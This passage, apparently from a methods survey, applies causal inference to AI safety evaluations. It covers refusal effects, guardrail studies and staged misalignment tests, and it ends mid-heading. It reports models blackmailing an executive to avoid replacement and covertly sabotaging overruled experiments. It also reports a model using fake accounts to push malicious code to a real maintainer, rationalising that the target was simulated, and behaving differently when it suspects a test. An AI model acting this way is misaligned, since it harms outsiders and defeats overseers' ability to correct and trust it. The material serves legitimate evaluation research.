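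Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that users gradually went back to commenting but kept breaking fewer rules. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the first-week effects. The counts are cumulative, so a deletion prevented about 0.12 violations in the first week and only about 0.08 over the next three weeks. The 28-day sample is also much smaller than the seven-day sample, and its interval for comments includes the seven-day estimate, so commenting may not have recovered at all.

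Hiding a comment had no statistically significant effect on any outcome. The estimate for first-time offenders used more than 700,000 users and was precise enough to rule out all but tiny changes in their rule-breaking over a week. Much of the difference between hiding and deleting a comment may come from the warning that accompanies a deletion.

The usual checks support the design. The number of comments didn't jump at either threshold, as it might if people were rewording comments to stay just below it. The researchers also repeated the analysis on users' behavior before the comment, which deleting it couldn't have affected, and none of the 48 estimates was statistically significant. Small changes to the bandwidth made little difference to the results.

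The results apply only to comments at the thresholds, and only to those that Facebook treated differently because they crossed one. They may not hold for an open threat that scores far above the deletion threshold, because a warning may not deter the person who posted it. Comments near the deletion threshold would otherwise have been hidden, so the study compares deletion with hiding, not with leaving the comment up. Because the two thresholds trigger different treatments, comparing their effects doesn't show how either effect changes with the score.

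The average effect at a threshold also depends on which users are near it. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, studied a tool that flags possibly damaging edits in 23 language editions of Wikipedia. Flags made other editors more likely to undo an edit, especially when its author was an established editor, whose work usually gets less scrutiny. If newcomers make a larger share of the edits at high scores than at the threshold, the average effect will differ between the two, even if the effect on each kind of editor is the same at every score.

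### Comparing prompts that a model sometimes refused

A language model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers the same prompt. *RAW* ("Refusal Aversion in the Wild"; Kireyev, 2026) uses this variation to estimate whether a refusal makes people leave. The data come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations from a public demo in 2023, and from a larger version of WildChat that keeps conversations with risky content.

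Let $T = 1$ if the model refuses the user's first message, and $Y = 1$ if the user then sends another message in the same conversation, which Kireyev calls re-engagement. The quantity of interest is

$$\tau = E[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid T = 1\,],$$

the average effect of a refusal on the conversations that received one. It says nothing about what a refusal would do to someone whose prompt the model never refuses.

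To separate the effect of a refusal from the effect of the prompt, Kireyev represents each prompt as an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. He adds a risk score from OpenAI's moderation classifier and keeps only prompts that score above 0.01. He assumes that, among prompts with the same embedding and risk score, refusals are unrelated to whether the user would have continued anyway. He also needs refused and answered prompts that have similar embeddings and risk scores.

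The simplest version matches each refused prompt with a similar one that the model answered. For example, GPT-4-Turbo received an identical request in ten conversations for a story in which a character from the film *Encanto* hypnotizes her cousin. It refused nine times and answered once. Matching on the risk score alone works much worse. It once paired a refused request for Python code "to destroy world" with an exam question about a facial nerve.

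Kireyev's main estimate uses all the conversations instead of only close matches. One statistical model predicts $\hat m_0(X)$, the chance that a user with prompt $X$ would continue after an answer. Another predicts $\hat e(X)$, the chance of a refusal. With $n_T$ refused conversations, the estimate is

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n_T}\left[\sum_{\text{refused}} \big(Y_i - \hat m_0(X_i)\big) - \sum_{\text{answered}} \frac{\hat e(X_i)}{1-\hat e(X_i)}\,\big(Y_i - \hat m_0(X_i)\big)\right].$$

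The first sum compares what refused users did with what the model predicts they would have done after an answer. In one of the nine refused *Encanto* conversations, the predicted chance of continuing was 29% and the user left, so that conversation contributes −0.29. The second sum corrects for errors in these predictions, giving most weight to the answered prompts that most resemble refused ones. The estimator is doubly robust, so with enough data it is right if either the predicted chance of continuing or the predicted chance of refusal is right. Neither prediction can correct for something the embedding does not capture. For example, a subtle sign of a jailbreak attempt may make a refusal more likely and also come from an unusually persistent user.

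Kireyev uses a sensitivity analysis to estimate how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to make a result statistically insignificant. The factor's strength, $\Gamma$, is the most it could multiply the odds of refusal for one conversation in a matched pair. Kireyev treats a required $\Gamma$ of 3 or more as strong, and six of the 13 main results reached that threshold. However, three of those six reached it when conversations were matched on risk score alone, which can pair quite different prompts, and the main estimates for two of those three weren't statistically significant anyway.

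### How much re-engagement falls after a refusal

Kireyev applied the method to 19 combinations of model and dataset and judged 13 precise enough for the main results. The table shows the estimated change in re-engagement, in percentage points. "Risky" means a WildChat sample chosen for its risky prompts.

| Model | Data | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
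| GPT-4-Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to 1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to 0.2 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
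| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to 0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to 0.3 |
| Llama-13b (no chat training) | LMSYS | 0.3 | −1.2 to 1.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | WildChat, risky | 8.2 | −5.9 to 22.2 |

Seven of the 13 models show a statistically significant loss, from 2.9 to 17.4 points. Adjusting for the prompt greatly changes the estimate for some models. Koala-13b's users were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the adjusted loss was 3 points.

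Kireyev's selection rule required an interval no more than 12 points wide, but Kireyev calculated the width as if every conversation came from a different person. The intervals in the table account for repeat users in WildChat, and four of them are wider than 12 points. When Kireyev used only a second grader to identify refusals, Vicuna-13b's loss shrank from 7.1 points to 1.8 and was no longer significant, while the other six losses remained.

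### Does the loss carry over to other users?

The best evidence on this comes from GPT-4o, which appears in two samples. A refusal lowered re-engagement by 7.6 points in general traffic but only 2.9 in the risky sample. Kireyev concludes that the effect depends partly on who the users are, and that companies should measure it on their own traffic.

That is plausible, but these two numbers support it only weakly. Their intervals overlap, and a rough calculation that treats the samples as independent gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the difference. The samples are also more similar than one would expect from their names. Both estimates use only prompts with a risk score above 0.01, which excludes 61% of the general sample. These prompts come from the same website and nearly the same months, and their median risk score is higher in the general sample (0.18 compared with 0.14).

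Neither sample can show what happens when a model refuses a plainly harmless request, because the method excludes those requests. People with an ordinary question might be more surprised by a refusal and more likely to leave, or they might just ask again.

The method also works poorly for models that refuse consistently. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky prompts it received, and nearly half of the prompts had an estimated refusal probability above 90%. The formula gives each answered conversation a weight of 9 at a refusal probability of 90%, and a weight of 49 at 98%, the highest value Kireyev allows. Although the sample had 1,608 refusals, the estimated loss of 24.5 points had an interval 23 points wide. Leaving out prompts with refusal probabilities below 10% or above 90% reduced the estimate to 18.0 points.

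More data of the same kind would help only slowly, because a model with a firm boundary produces few mixed cases however many people use it. The problem may be growing, since Kireyev's models date from 2023 to 2025 and the newer ones that Jordan screened gave mixed decisions on very few prompts. Studies like this one are therefore most likely to miss the models that refuse most predictably, and we can't assume that users of those models react like users of less predictable ones.

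### What it means when a user keeps talking

Re-engagement doesn't measure safety. Someone who leaves after a refusal may have given up on a harmful plan, or may be a nurse who now has to guess at a dose. Staying can also be a bad sign. Among the non-empty messages that followed a refusal, 58% retried or rephrased the request and another 20% used jailbreak-style tactics.

Only GPT-3.5-turbo had an estimate clearly above zero, though it was not statistically significant. Of the messages its users sent after a refusal, 41% were empty. An empty message makes the model generate another reply, and in a spot check that reply often contained what the model had just refused to write. Its users' high re-engagement was therefore partly a sign that the safeguard was failing.

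The measure also counts a conversation as a loss when the user opens a new one and sends the same prompt again. In about 80% of matched pairs in the three largest WildChat samples, both prompts came from the same internet address, which means many people were sending near-identical prompts in more than one conversation. Kireyev acknowledges that the estimates therefore can't show how many customers a company loses.

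### Systems that hand some cases to people

Some AI systems pass difficult cases to a person instead of refusing them. For example, a hospital might let a model read some X-rays and send the rest to a doctor. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) proposes ways to estimate whether handing over a case makes the decision more accurate. The system scores each case by how much it would benefit from human judgment, and a person decides every case that scores above a threshold.

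If the model's own answers are available for the cases the system handed to a person, regression discontinuity is unnecessary, because the person's answers can be compared with the model's on all of those cases. On a set of chest X-rays, handing the top 20% of cases to a person raised accuracy on the men's X-rays among them by 26 points. The gain for women was smaller and not statistically significant.

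An outside auditor may not have the model's answers on cases that were passed to people. The auditor can then use regression discontinuity to compare human accuracy just above the threshold for passing cases on with model accuracy just below it. The continuity assumption could fail if people try harder when they know a case was too difficult for the system.

In a test on artificial data, the effect at the threshold was misleading. When the model kept only 20% of cases, handing over a case at the threshold reduced accuracy by about 36 points, but the average effect across all the cases handed over was a gain of more than 9 points. The low threshold sent people many cases that the model would have handled better, along with others that people handled much better. Someone who saw only the estimate at the threshold might have stopped handing over cases altogether instead of moving the threshold.

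On four real datasets, most estimates at the threshold were statistically insignificant, partly because the test sets were small. One exception was hate speech classification, where a person was about 35 percentage points more accurate than the model at a threshold that assigned 90% of cases to the model.

A guardrail is a filter that blocks risky requests. The company that runs it can generate and grade the blocked answers, but it still needs a method such as regression discontinuity to estimate how a block affects users.

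### What a guardrail study would need

Suppose a company blocks every request whose risk score reaches a cutoff and wants to know how a block affects whether people finish their work. To estimate the effect at the cutoff, it needs the score of every request, including those it allowed, and a record of which ones it blocked. It also needs to measure an outcome that matters more than the user's next message, such as whether people found the information elsewhere. That may require a survey.

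Users who reword a blocked request create a further difficulty, because the first block changes the score of the next request. Ghosh and Wager (2025), in *Non-parametric Causal Inference in Dynamic Thresholding Designs*, show that the standard method doesn't apply when treatment affects later scores. They propose a different quantity to estimate:

$$\tau = \frac{\partial V^Y / \partial c}{\partial V^A / \partial c},$$

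where $V^Y$ is the expected total of a user's outcomes over time, $V^A$ the expected number of times the user gets the treatment, and $c$ the cutoff. Suppose that lowering the cutoff slightly leads to 1,300 more blocks, including blocks on reworded requests, and 260 fewer finished tasks. Each additional block then costs 0.2 tasks. This is useful for deciding whether to move the cutoff a little, but it is still a local effect.

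To estimate the effect of blocking at scores above the cutoff, the company could compare two products with different cutoffs, using the method that Cattaneo and colleagues applied to Colombian loans. Suppose a chat app blocks requests from a score of 0.6 and a coding tool from 0.8. Just below 0.6, where both products answer, 75% of chat users and 83% of coding users return within a week. At 0.7, where only the coding tool answers, the figures are 60% and 78%. If the gap would still be 8 points at 0.7 with both products answering, then 70% of chat users would have returned after an answer, so the block lowers their return rate by 10 percentage points.

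That gap could easily change. High-scoring requests to the coding tool may come from security professionals who will return the next day, while many high-scoring chat users may be testing the filter. If the gap were 18 points at 0.7, the block would have no effect. Sun points out that the assumption of a constant gap can't be tested and that the estimate is wrong if the gap varies even slightly. The company could also report Okamoto and Ozaki's bounds, which are wider but contain the constant-gap estimate if the observed data fit their monotonicity assumptions.

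The alternative is to compare people with similar covariates, such as their occupation, past requests and the topic of the current one. In Boston, this worked for some applicants because luck on an entrance exam gave similar students different ranks. *Noise-Induced Randomization in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2020) develops the related idea that measurement error in a score can act like a lottery near the cutoff, but warns that not every score has such error. A guardrail normally gives the same text the same score. If the covariates included the full text, there would be no overlap, because requests with the same text would get the same decision. If they include only the topic, two people asking about the same poison can have different scores because one mentions a neighbor, not because of luck.

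Random assignment would avoid much of this. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes tie-breaking designs, in which chance decides who gets the treatment at the threshold. A company could go further and randomly assign users of one product to cutoffs of 0.6 and 0.8, if it considered both acceptable. The two groups would be alike on average, so comparing them would give the effect at every score between the cutoffs without assuming a constant gap. The company still couldn't responsibly answer the most dangerous requests as an experiment.

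Without randomization, both methods depend on the assumption that the available data account for what people intend to do. This is the most doubtful assumption. If it is wrong, differences in intent could change the gap between two products or make similar-looking users behave differently. The company can look for signs of such differences among requests that the guardrail allows, as Angrist and Rokkanen did among exam-school applicants. But it can't see how people above the highest cutoff would behave without a block, and harmful intent is probably most common among them.

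## Staged high-stakes scenarios and behavior in routine work

A guardrail's risk score ranks requests, which makes it clear what being further from the cutoff means, but staged dilemmas have no such score. To see whether a model will break a rule, a tester gives it a goal, blocks the permitted way of reaching it, leaves a forbidden way open and makes failure appear to have serious consequences. This changes the model's incentives, available actions and apparent stakes all at once, and routine work may differ from the scenario in all three.

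When cases differ along a single running variable, researchers can estimate a slope and extrapolate a short distance. Ten features that can each be present or absent produce 1,024 possible scenarios, which have no natural order. Features can also interact, so removing a deadline might make no difference when the forbidden route is easy but a large difference when it is hard.

### Blackmail and covert sabotage

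Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) made this kind of test widely known. Models from several developers worked as email agents for fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he dropped the plan. In separate tests, either the threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's goal and the company's could be enough to produce harmful behavior.

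The researchers also had Claude Opus 4 consider whether it was in a test before it acted. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test. The model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested. However, the researchers did not randomly assign these beliefs, so whatever led the model to call a run real may also have made blackmail more likely in that run.

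Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested newer models in new scenarios. In one, a research agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment and been overruled by its colleagues. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and intervened openly in another eight. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one of 20 runs, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs combined. Several of those ten intervened without permission but told the team, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of its 20 runs.

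These numbers are a poor basis for ranking models. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario by trying versions on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and they warn that another model's low rate may only mean they didn't find a version that triggers the behavior in that model. The samples are also small. Eleven covert runs in 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 74%, and by the rule of three, zero in 20 is compatible with a rate of up to 15%.

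The same scenario can also produce opposite failures, too much obedience and too little, which a single failure rate would combine. In another test, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a company founder who was hiding a $35,000 payment from his investors. In one run, it sent a misleading notice and removed the payment from a spreadsheet. In a second, it refused to send the notice. In a third, it sent the notice, then passed the founder's records to a lawyer and warned investors, although he had told it to stop.

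### Replaying the July 2026 incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well models could break into simulated networks, with internet access enabled and the developers' cyber safeguards disabled. In the worst run, Claude Mythos 5 ran out of permitted approaches and targeted a real software maintainer who had nothing to do with the exercise. It tried to get malicious code into the maintainer's project and used fake accounts to apply pressure. The attempt failed, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs.

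During the attack, Mythos 5 described its target as part of the simulation. To test whether better information would have stopped the attack, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the run from just before the model submitted the code. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers removed misleading words such as "personas" from this summary, then added as many as 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer had no real connection to the exercise, that the attack would affect real people, and that the maintainer was outside the authorized targets. Another program made up the responses to the model's actions, so nothing reached the internet.

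Järviniemi and colleagues ran 25 replays with each even number of clarifications from zero to 16. Separately, they asked Mythos 5 direct questions about the situation. With about four clarifications, the model usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. But its behavior didn't change, and it continued the attack in all 25 replays with all 16 clarifications. When the team then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in only three of 25 replays.

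The first 16 clarifications did nothing, but the seventeenth stopped most of the attacks, probably because it was an order and the others were facts. Extrapolating from the first 16 would not have predicted this. There were still three attacks in 25 trials, which is consistent with a true rate between about 4% and 30%, so the order was effective but not reliable.

Every replay begins partway through an attack, with a summary that already lists the malicious submission as a possible next step. The results therefore measure how often the model stops an attack already under way, which can differ from how often it would start one. In separate tests, UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview never sabotaged safety research spontaneously but continued existing sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6.

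The longer an attack lasted, the more often Mythos 5 answered that the maintainer was part of the simulation. The researchers had another model review what Mythos 5 had observed. That model judged that the observations pointed away from any link to the exercise in 18 of 25 runs and toward a link in one. Many of the reasons Mythos 5 gave were invalid. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign of a staged target, though many real developers keep such a file. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid reason, and all supported the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real.

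Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training favored models whose conclusions let them finish the task. They acknowledge that their evidence about the cause is indirect, because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. Of the seven in the main comparison, six often continued the attack in cases where, if asked, they would say it would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never continued it. But the size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

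Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that Anthropic considered the case about as serious as an earlier one in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software index. Anthropic and AISI agree that newer models behaved much better, but they don't agree on why. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models recognized the test.

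The original evaluation was unusual. Some of its instructions mistakenly prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution, and XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried the prohibited route in seven of ten such runs. AISI acknowledged that its design choices had partly enabled the behavior. The nine runs in 43 involved real victims, but they are no better for estimating behavior in ordinary use than the results of many simulations.

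### The same temptation in 100 scenarios

To test whether the incident was isolated, Järviniemi and colleagues generated 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with an authorized target and a record of failed attempts to reach it. They ran eight models between 200 and 500 times each. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party, its main reason for stopping short in other runs, and how often it concluded that its tools were returning fake results.

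| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short | Concluded that results were fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
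| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |

The incident was therefore not a fluke, at least for Mythos 5. But the 60% rate here is nearly three times the 21% (nine in 43) from the original evaluation, even though it counts only attempts at the final step, while the 21% counts any unauthorized action that affected outsiders. This may be partly because every run here started after a string of failures.

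Two models can also have the same rate for different reasons. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it couldn't see a way past the obstacles, so it might attack if they were smaller. Opus 4.8's 8% may also be too low, because it reached the limit on the length of its working record in 153 of its 200 runs.

The results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are the clearest sign that models can't be ranked on a single scale, because two staged tests, OpenAI's honeypot test and AISI's scenarios, ranked them in opposite orders. Astra did better than Sol in the honeypot test and in OpenAI's replays of ordinary coding work, but in AISI's scenarios it attempted an attack more than four times as often as Sol.

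Astra's high rate may come from its belief that nothing it did was real. That would make the result less worrying, but it would not fully excuse the attacks, which still broke the instructions. The belief can also be mistaken. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that models reasoned about being in a simulation in 0.76% of OpenAI's internal traffic, where the work was real.

### How often models recognize a test

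A staged test can overstate the danger if the model thinks the scenario is fake, because it may take actions it would avoid if it believed the victims were real. The test can also understate the danger, because a model that thinks its ethics are being tested may behave unusually well.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study by OpenAI, reports three measures of awareness of being tested. GPT-5.2 produced all the material, and separate copies of it acted as judges. The first measure is whether a judge, given a complete transcript and asked directly, labels it a test. The second is whether the model's own reasoning mentions being in an evaluation. The third, which OpenAI calls metagaming, is whether the model reasons about how someone will oversee or grade it.

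| Measure | Tests | Production conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Judge labels the transcript a test (all tests) | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Model's reasoning mentions an evaluation (alignment tests) | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Metagaming (alignment tests) | 61.9–76.0% | 0.12% |

The first row shows that the tests are easy to recognize, but it doesn't show that the model recognized them while it was working. The judges relied heavily on obvious cues in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". Many of the production conversations they mislabeled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

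A model can recognize a test when asked far more often than it considers the possibility unprompted. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 identified the scenario as at least partly an alignment test in 45% of cases when researchers asked about its purpose afterward, but that possibility had appeared in its reasoning in only 2% of runs.

Models don't always recognize tests at high rates. Replayed conversations had rates within a factor of 2.6 of production on all three measures. Souly, Kirk and colleagues also built staged runs that the tested models couldn't reliably distinguish from real deployment data (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026).

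### Whether recognition changes what a model does

Suppose a model takes a share $a$ of cases to be tests. If it fails with probability $f_T$ when it believes that it is in a test and $f_R$ when it doesn't, its failure rate is

$$F = a f_T + (1-a) f_R .$$

If $f_T$ and $f_R$ are equal, recognition doesn't matter, however common it is. If they differ, the same scenario gives different rates in a test and in use. As an illustration, take $a$ as 99% in testing and 5.4% in production, and use Claude Opus 4's blackmail rates of 6.5% and 55.1%. The test would then show a failure rate of about 7%, and the same situations in production would produce one of about 52%. (These figures come from different models and settings, so this is not a forecast for either.)

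The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro were very different. In the research-sabotage scenario, Lynch and colleagues found covert sabotage in seven of the 12 runs in which the model said it suspected a test and in four of the eight in which it didn't. With those shares, the formula gives a sabotage rate of 58% in testing and 50% in production. These 20 runs are too few to show whether recognizing a test greatly raised the rate, greatly lowered it or had no effect.

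OpenAI's judge models labeled decisions as influenced by test awareness more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations. This is direct evidence that test awareness sometimes affects decisions, but it relies on one model's interpretation of another's reasoning, and that reasoning may not show the real cause of the decision.

The disagreement between Anthropic and AISI depends on the same question. Later Claude models attacked far less than Mythos 5 and suspected an alignment test far more often. In the replays, Järviniemi and colleagues noticed that models that reasoned about being in such a test generally didn't attack, and they think this may partly explain Opus 5.5's clean record. But a model trained to care about harm might also pay more attention to signs that it is being tested. A convincing experiment would run the same scenario with and without the clues that reveal the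 test, so that the researchers rather than the model determine which runs look real.

### Training that carries over to other situations

If better training explains the improvement, it matters what the model learned. A company can train a model on situations resembling a staged test until it passes. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports that training older Claude models this way improved their scores on the test but not on separate audits of their behavior.

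Less direct training worked better. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehavior in a test built from fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. The model could not have passed by memorizing similar scenes, because in training the person had to make the difficult choice, while in the test the model did. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

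This supports both sides of the argument over staged tests. A model can learn something general enough to improve its conduct in situations unlike its training, which gives some reason to hope that good behavior under pressure predicts good behavior elsewhere. But a good score can also come from narrow practice, and the score alone doesn't show which kind of training produced it. The separate audits do show this, but only while developers avoid training on similar cases.

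Mythos 5 could give the right answer about the maintainer when asked and still continue the attack, so good ethical advice doesn't guarantee good conduct during a long task. AISI suggests that Anthropic's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to difficult, many-step work. The advice training in *Teaching Claude Why* changed what models did in fictional dilemmas, but that doesn't show it would have changed what Mythos 5 did after many failed attempts to break into a network.

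### From a staged rate to routine work

Staged tests have a good record of identifying what can happen. A year after the blackmail experiments, Lynch and colleagues could point to a similar real case. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a popular charting library, rejected a contribution from an autonomous AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. The experiments had shown that an agent whose goal is blocked might use leverage it has over a person, though not how often this would happen. Varying the scenario can also suggest a remedy, as adding an explicit prohibition did in AISI's replays.

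Estimating how often a model would attack in routine work also requires knowing what share of real tasks resemble the staged scenario. Suppose Mythos 5 attacked in 60% of such tasks. If one agent task in a million put it in a position like those AISI staged, there would be six attacks in ten million tasks. If one in a thousand did, there would be 6,000. Nobody has published that share. It can't be inferred from the close agreement between Petri and WildChat rankings either, because rankings of models don't measure how often such situations arise.

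Searches of past transcripts can find actual incidents, but the rate depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, separate from AISI's, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. Anthropic found three of them among about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, or about one per 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts from its internal testing and training and found none as serious beyond those four, or about one per 120 million.

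The second figure is about 2,500 times lower, mostly because the larger collection includes many tasks that offered no opportunity for this behavior. Only 9.2 million of its transcripts showed enough sign of internet access for Anthropic to examine them further. All four incidents happened in exercises from one evaluation partner, where the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation and a configuration error then connected it to the open internet. Neither collection was a sample of customers' work, so neither figure estimates how often Claude does this for customers.

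## Capability threshold tests and performance away from the threshold

A model that tries to break into a network can succeed only if it has the skill. Developers therefore test dangerous skills separately from behavior and use the results to choose safeguards before a release. A capability threshold is a level of skill at which a developer has committed to apply stricter safeguards.

### Crossing a threshold or being unable to rule it out

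Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Nobody can safely test either ability directly, so Anthropic uses substitutes, such as virology questions and exercises in designing DNA fragments that get past the screening of DNA orders.

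Suppose a developer sets a threshold at 80% on a 60-question exam. A model with 36 right answers has a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 71%, which is entirely below the threshold. A model with 55 right answers has an interval of about 82% to 96%, so it has crossed the threshold. With 45 right answers, the interval runs from 63% to 84%, and the exam can't show which side the model is on. A developer that applies stricter safeguards only when a model has clearly crossed the threshold would release this model with weaker ones, while a developer that applies them unless crossing is ruled out would use the stricter ones. A longer exam would narrow the interval, but it wouldn't show whether exam scores predict how much the model would help a novice in a laboratory.

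In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, and Claude Sonnet 4 under the weaker ASL-2. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold, but it could not rule this out, and it called the ASL-3 safeguards precautionary and provisional. It judged that Sonnet 4 hadn't improved enough to need those safeguards. As a precaution, Anthropic compiled scores from every version of each model it tested, including versions without safety training. It based its final decisions on the abilities of the versions it was considering for release and on trends during training.

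In the 2026 Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic says it is still difficult to be fully confident whether a model has crossed the CB-1 threshold. It treated Sonnet 5 as having crossed because Sonnet 5 was more capable than Sonnet 4.6, which it had already treated that way as a precaution. A precautionary decision about one model can therefore carry over to its successors even if no one has established that the first model crossed the threshold. Anthropic adds that it may analyze whether a model has crossed in less detail once it has the necessary safeguards in place.

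Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having CB-1 capabilities and judges that it doesn't reach CB-2. Anthropic still gave it broader safeguards than Claude Opus 5, limiting access to biology research abilities that people could use for good or harm. Safeguards can therefore become stricter before a model reaches the next threshold.

People can also disagree about whether the same evidence shows that a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress, which requires capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, investigated the company. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read the resulting report as showing that Anthropic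 had already met the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

### Why a few releases don't make a regression discontinuity

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 appear to fall just on either side of a cutoff. They scored 167.93 and 169.12 on an index that combines many of Anthropic's capability tests, and only Opus 5.5 got the broader safeguards. If people misuse the two models at different rates, the safeguards may not be the reason.

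But the index didn't decide which safeguards each model got. Anthropic estimated that Sonnet 5.5's ability to develop new weapons was well below that of Opus 5.5, so they weren't close on the quality that mattered. Regression discontinuity also needs many cases near the cutoff, so that other differences average out. With one model on each side, a difference in misuse could just as well come from the models' prices, training or customers.

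Adding older releases wouldn't solve this, because Anthropic has changed its thresholds and tests since Opus 4. The staff who choose the safeguards also see the scores before deciding and can order more tests, which is close to the precise manipulation that invalidates the method. Few current models could serve as an untreated group for CB-1, since Anthropic treats even its small model, Haiku 5.5, as meeting that threshold.

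A better experiment is to run one model with and without the safeguards. Opus 4 gave harmful answers to 1.57% of clearly harmful requests without the ASL-3 safeguards and 1.24% with them. When Anthropic reran the biology prompts, the safeguards blocked every harmful answer. This is direct evidence about the answers to those prompts, but it doesn't show what someone who wanted a weapon would do after being blocked.

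### How success depends on difficulty

Capability tests have borderline cases of their own, which are tasks that a model passes about half the time. Testers often describe the relation between success and difficulty with a logistic curve. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the version that METR uses. If $t$ is the time a skilled person needs for a task and $p$ is the probability that the model succeeds, then

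$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\log_2 t .$$

The number $a$ represents the model's ability, and $b$ is how much the left side falls each time the task doubles in length.

Results on some tasks are much more informative about $a$ than others. A small increase in $a$ raises $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times that increase, and the variance of a single pass or fail is also $p(1-p)$. Statisticians define the information in one result as the square of this sensitivity divided by the variance:

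$$I(a) = \frac{[\,p(1-p)\,]^2}{p(1-p)} = p(1-p).$$

This is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and 0.0099 when $p$ is 99%, so one attempt at a task that the model passes half the time gives about as much information about $a$ as 25 attempts at tasks that it passes 99% of the time. To estimate $a$ with a standard error of 0.2, a tester needs 100 attempts at the 50% point or about 2,500 at the 99% point.

That is a good reason to test near the limit of a model's ability. But the gain in efficiency applies only to estimating $a$, and $a$ predicts success on easy tasks only if the curve has the right shape in that range.

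### Lapses

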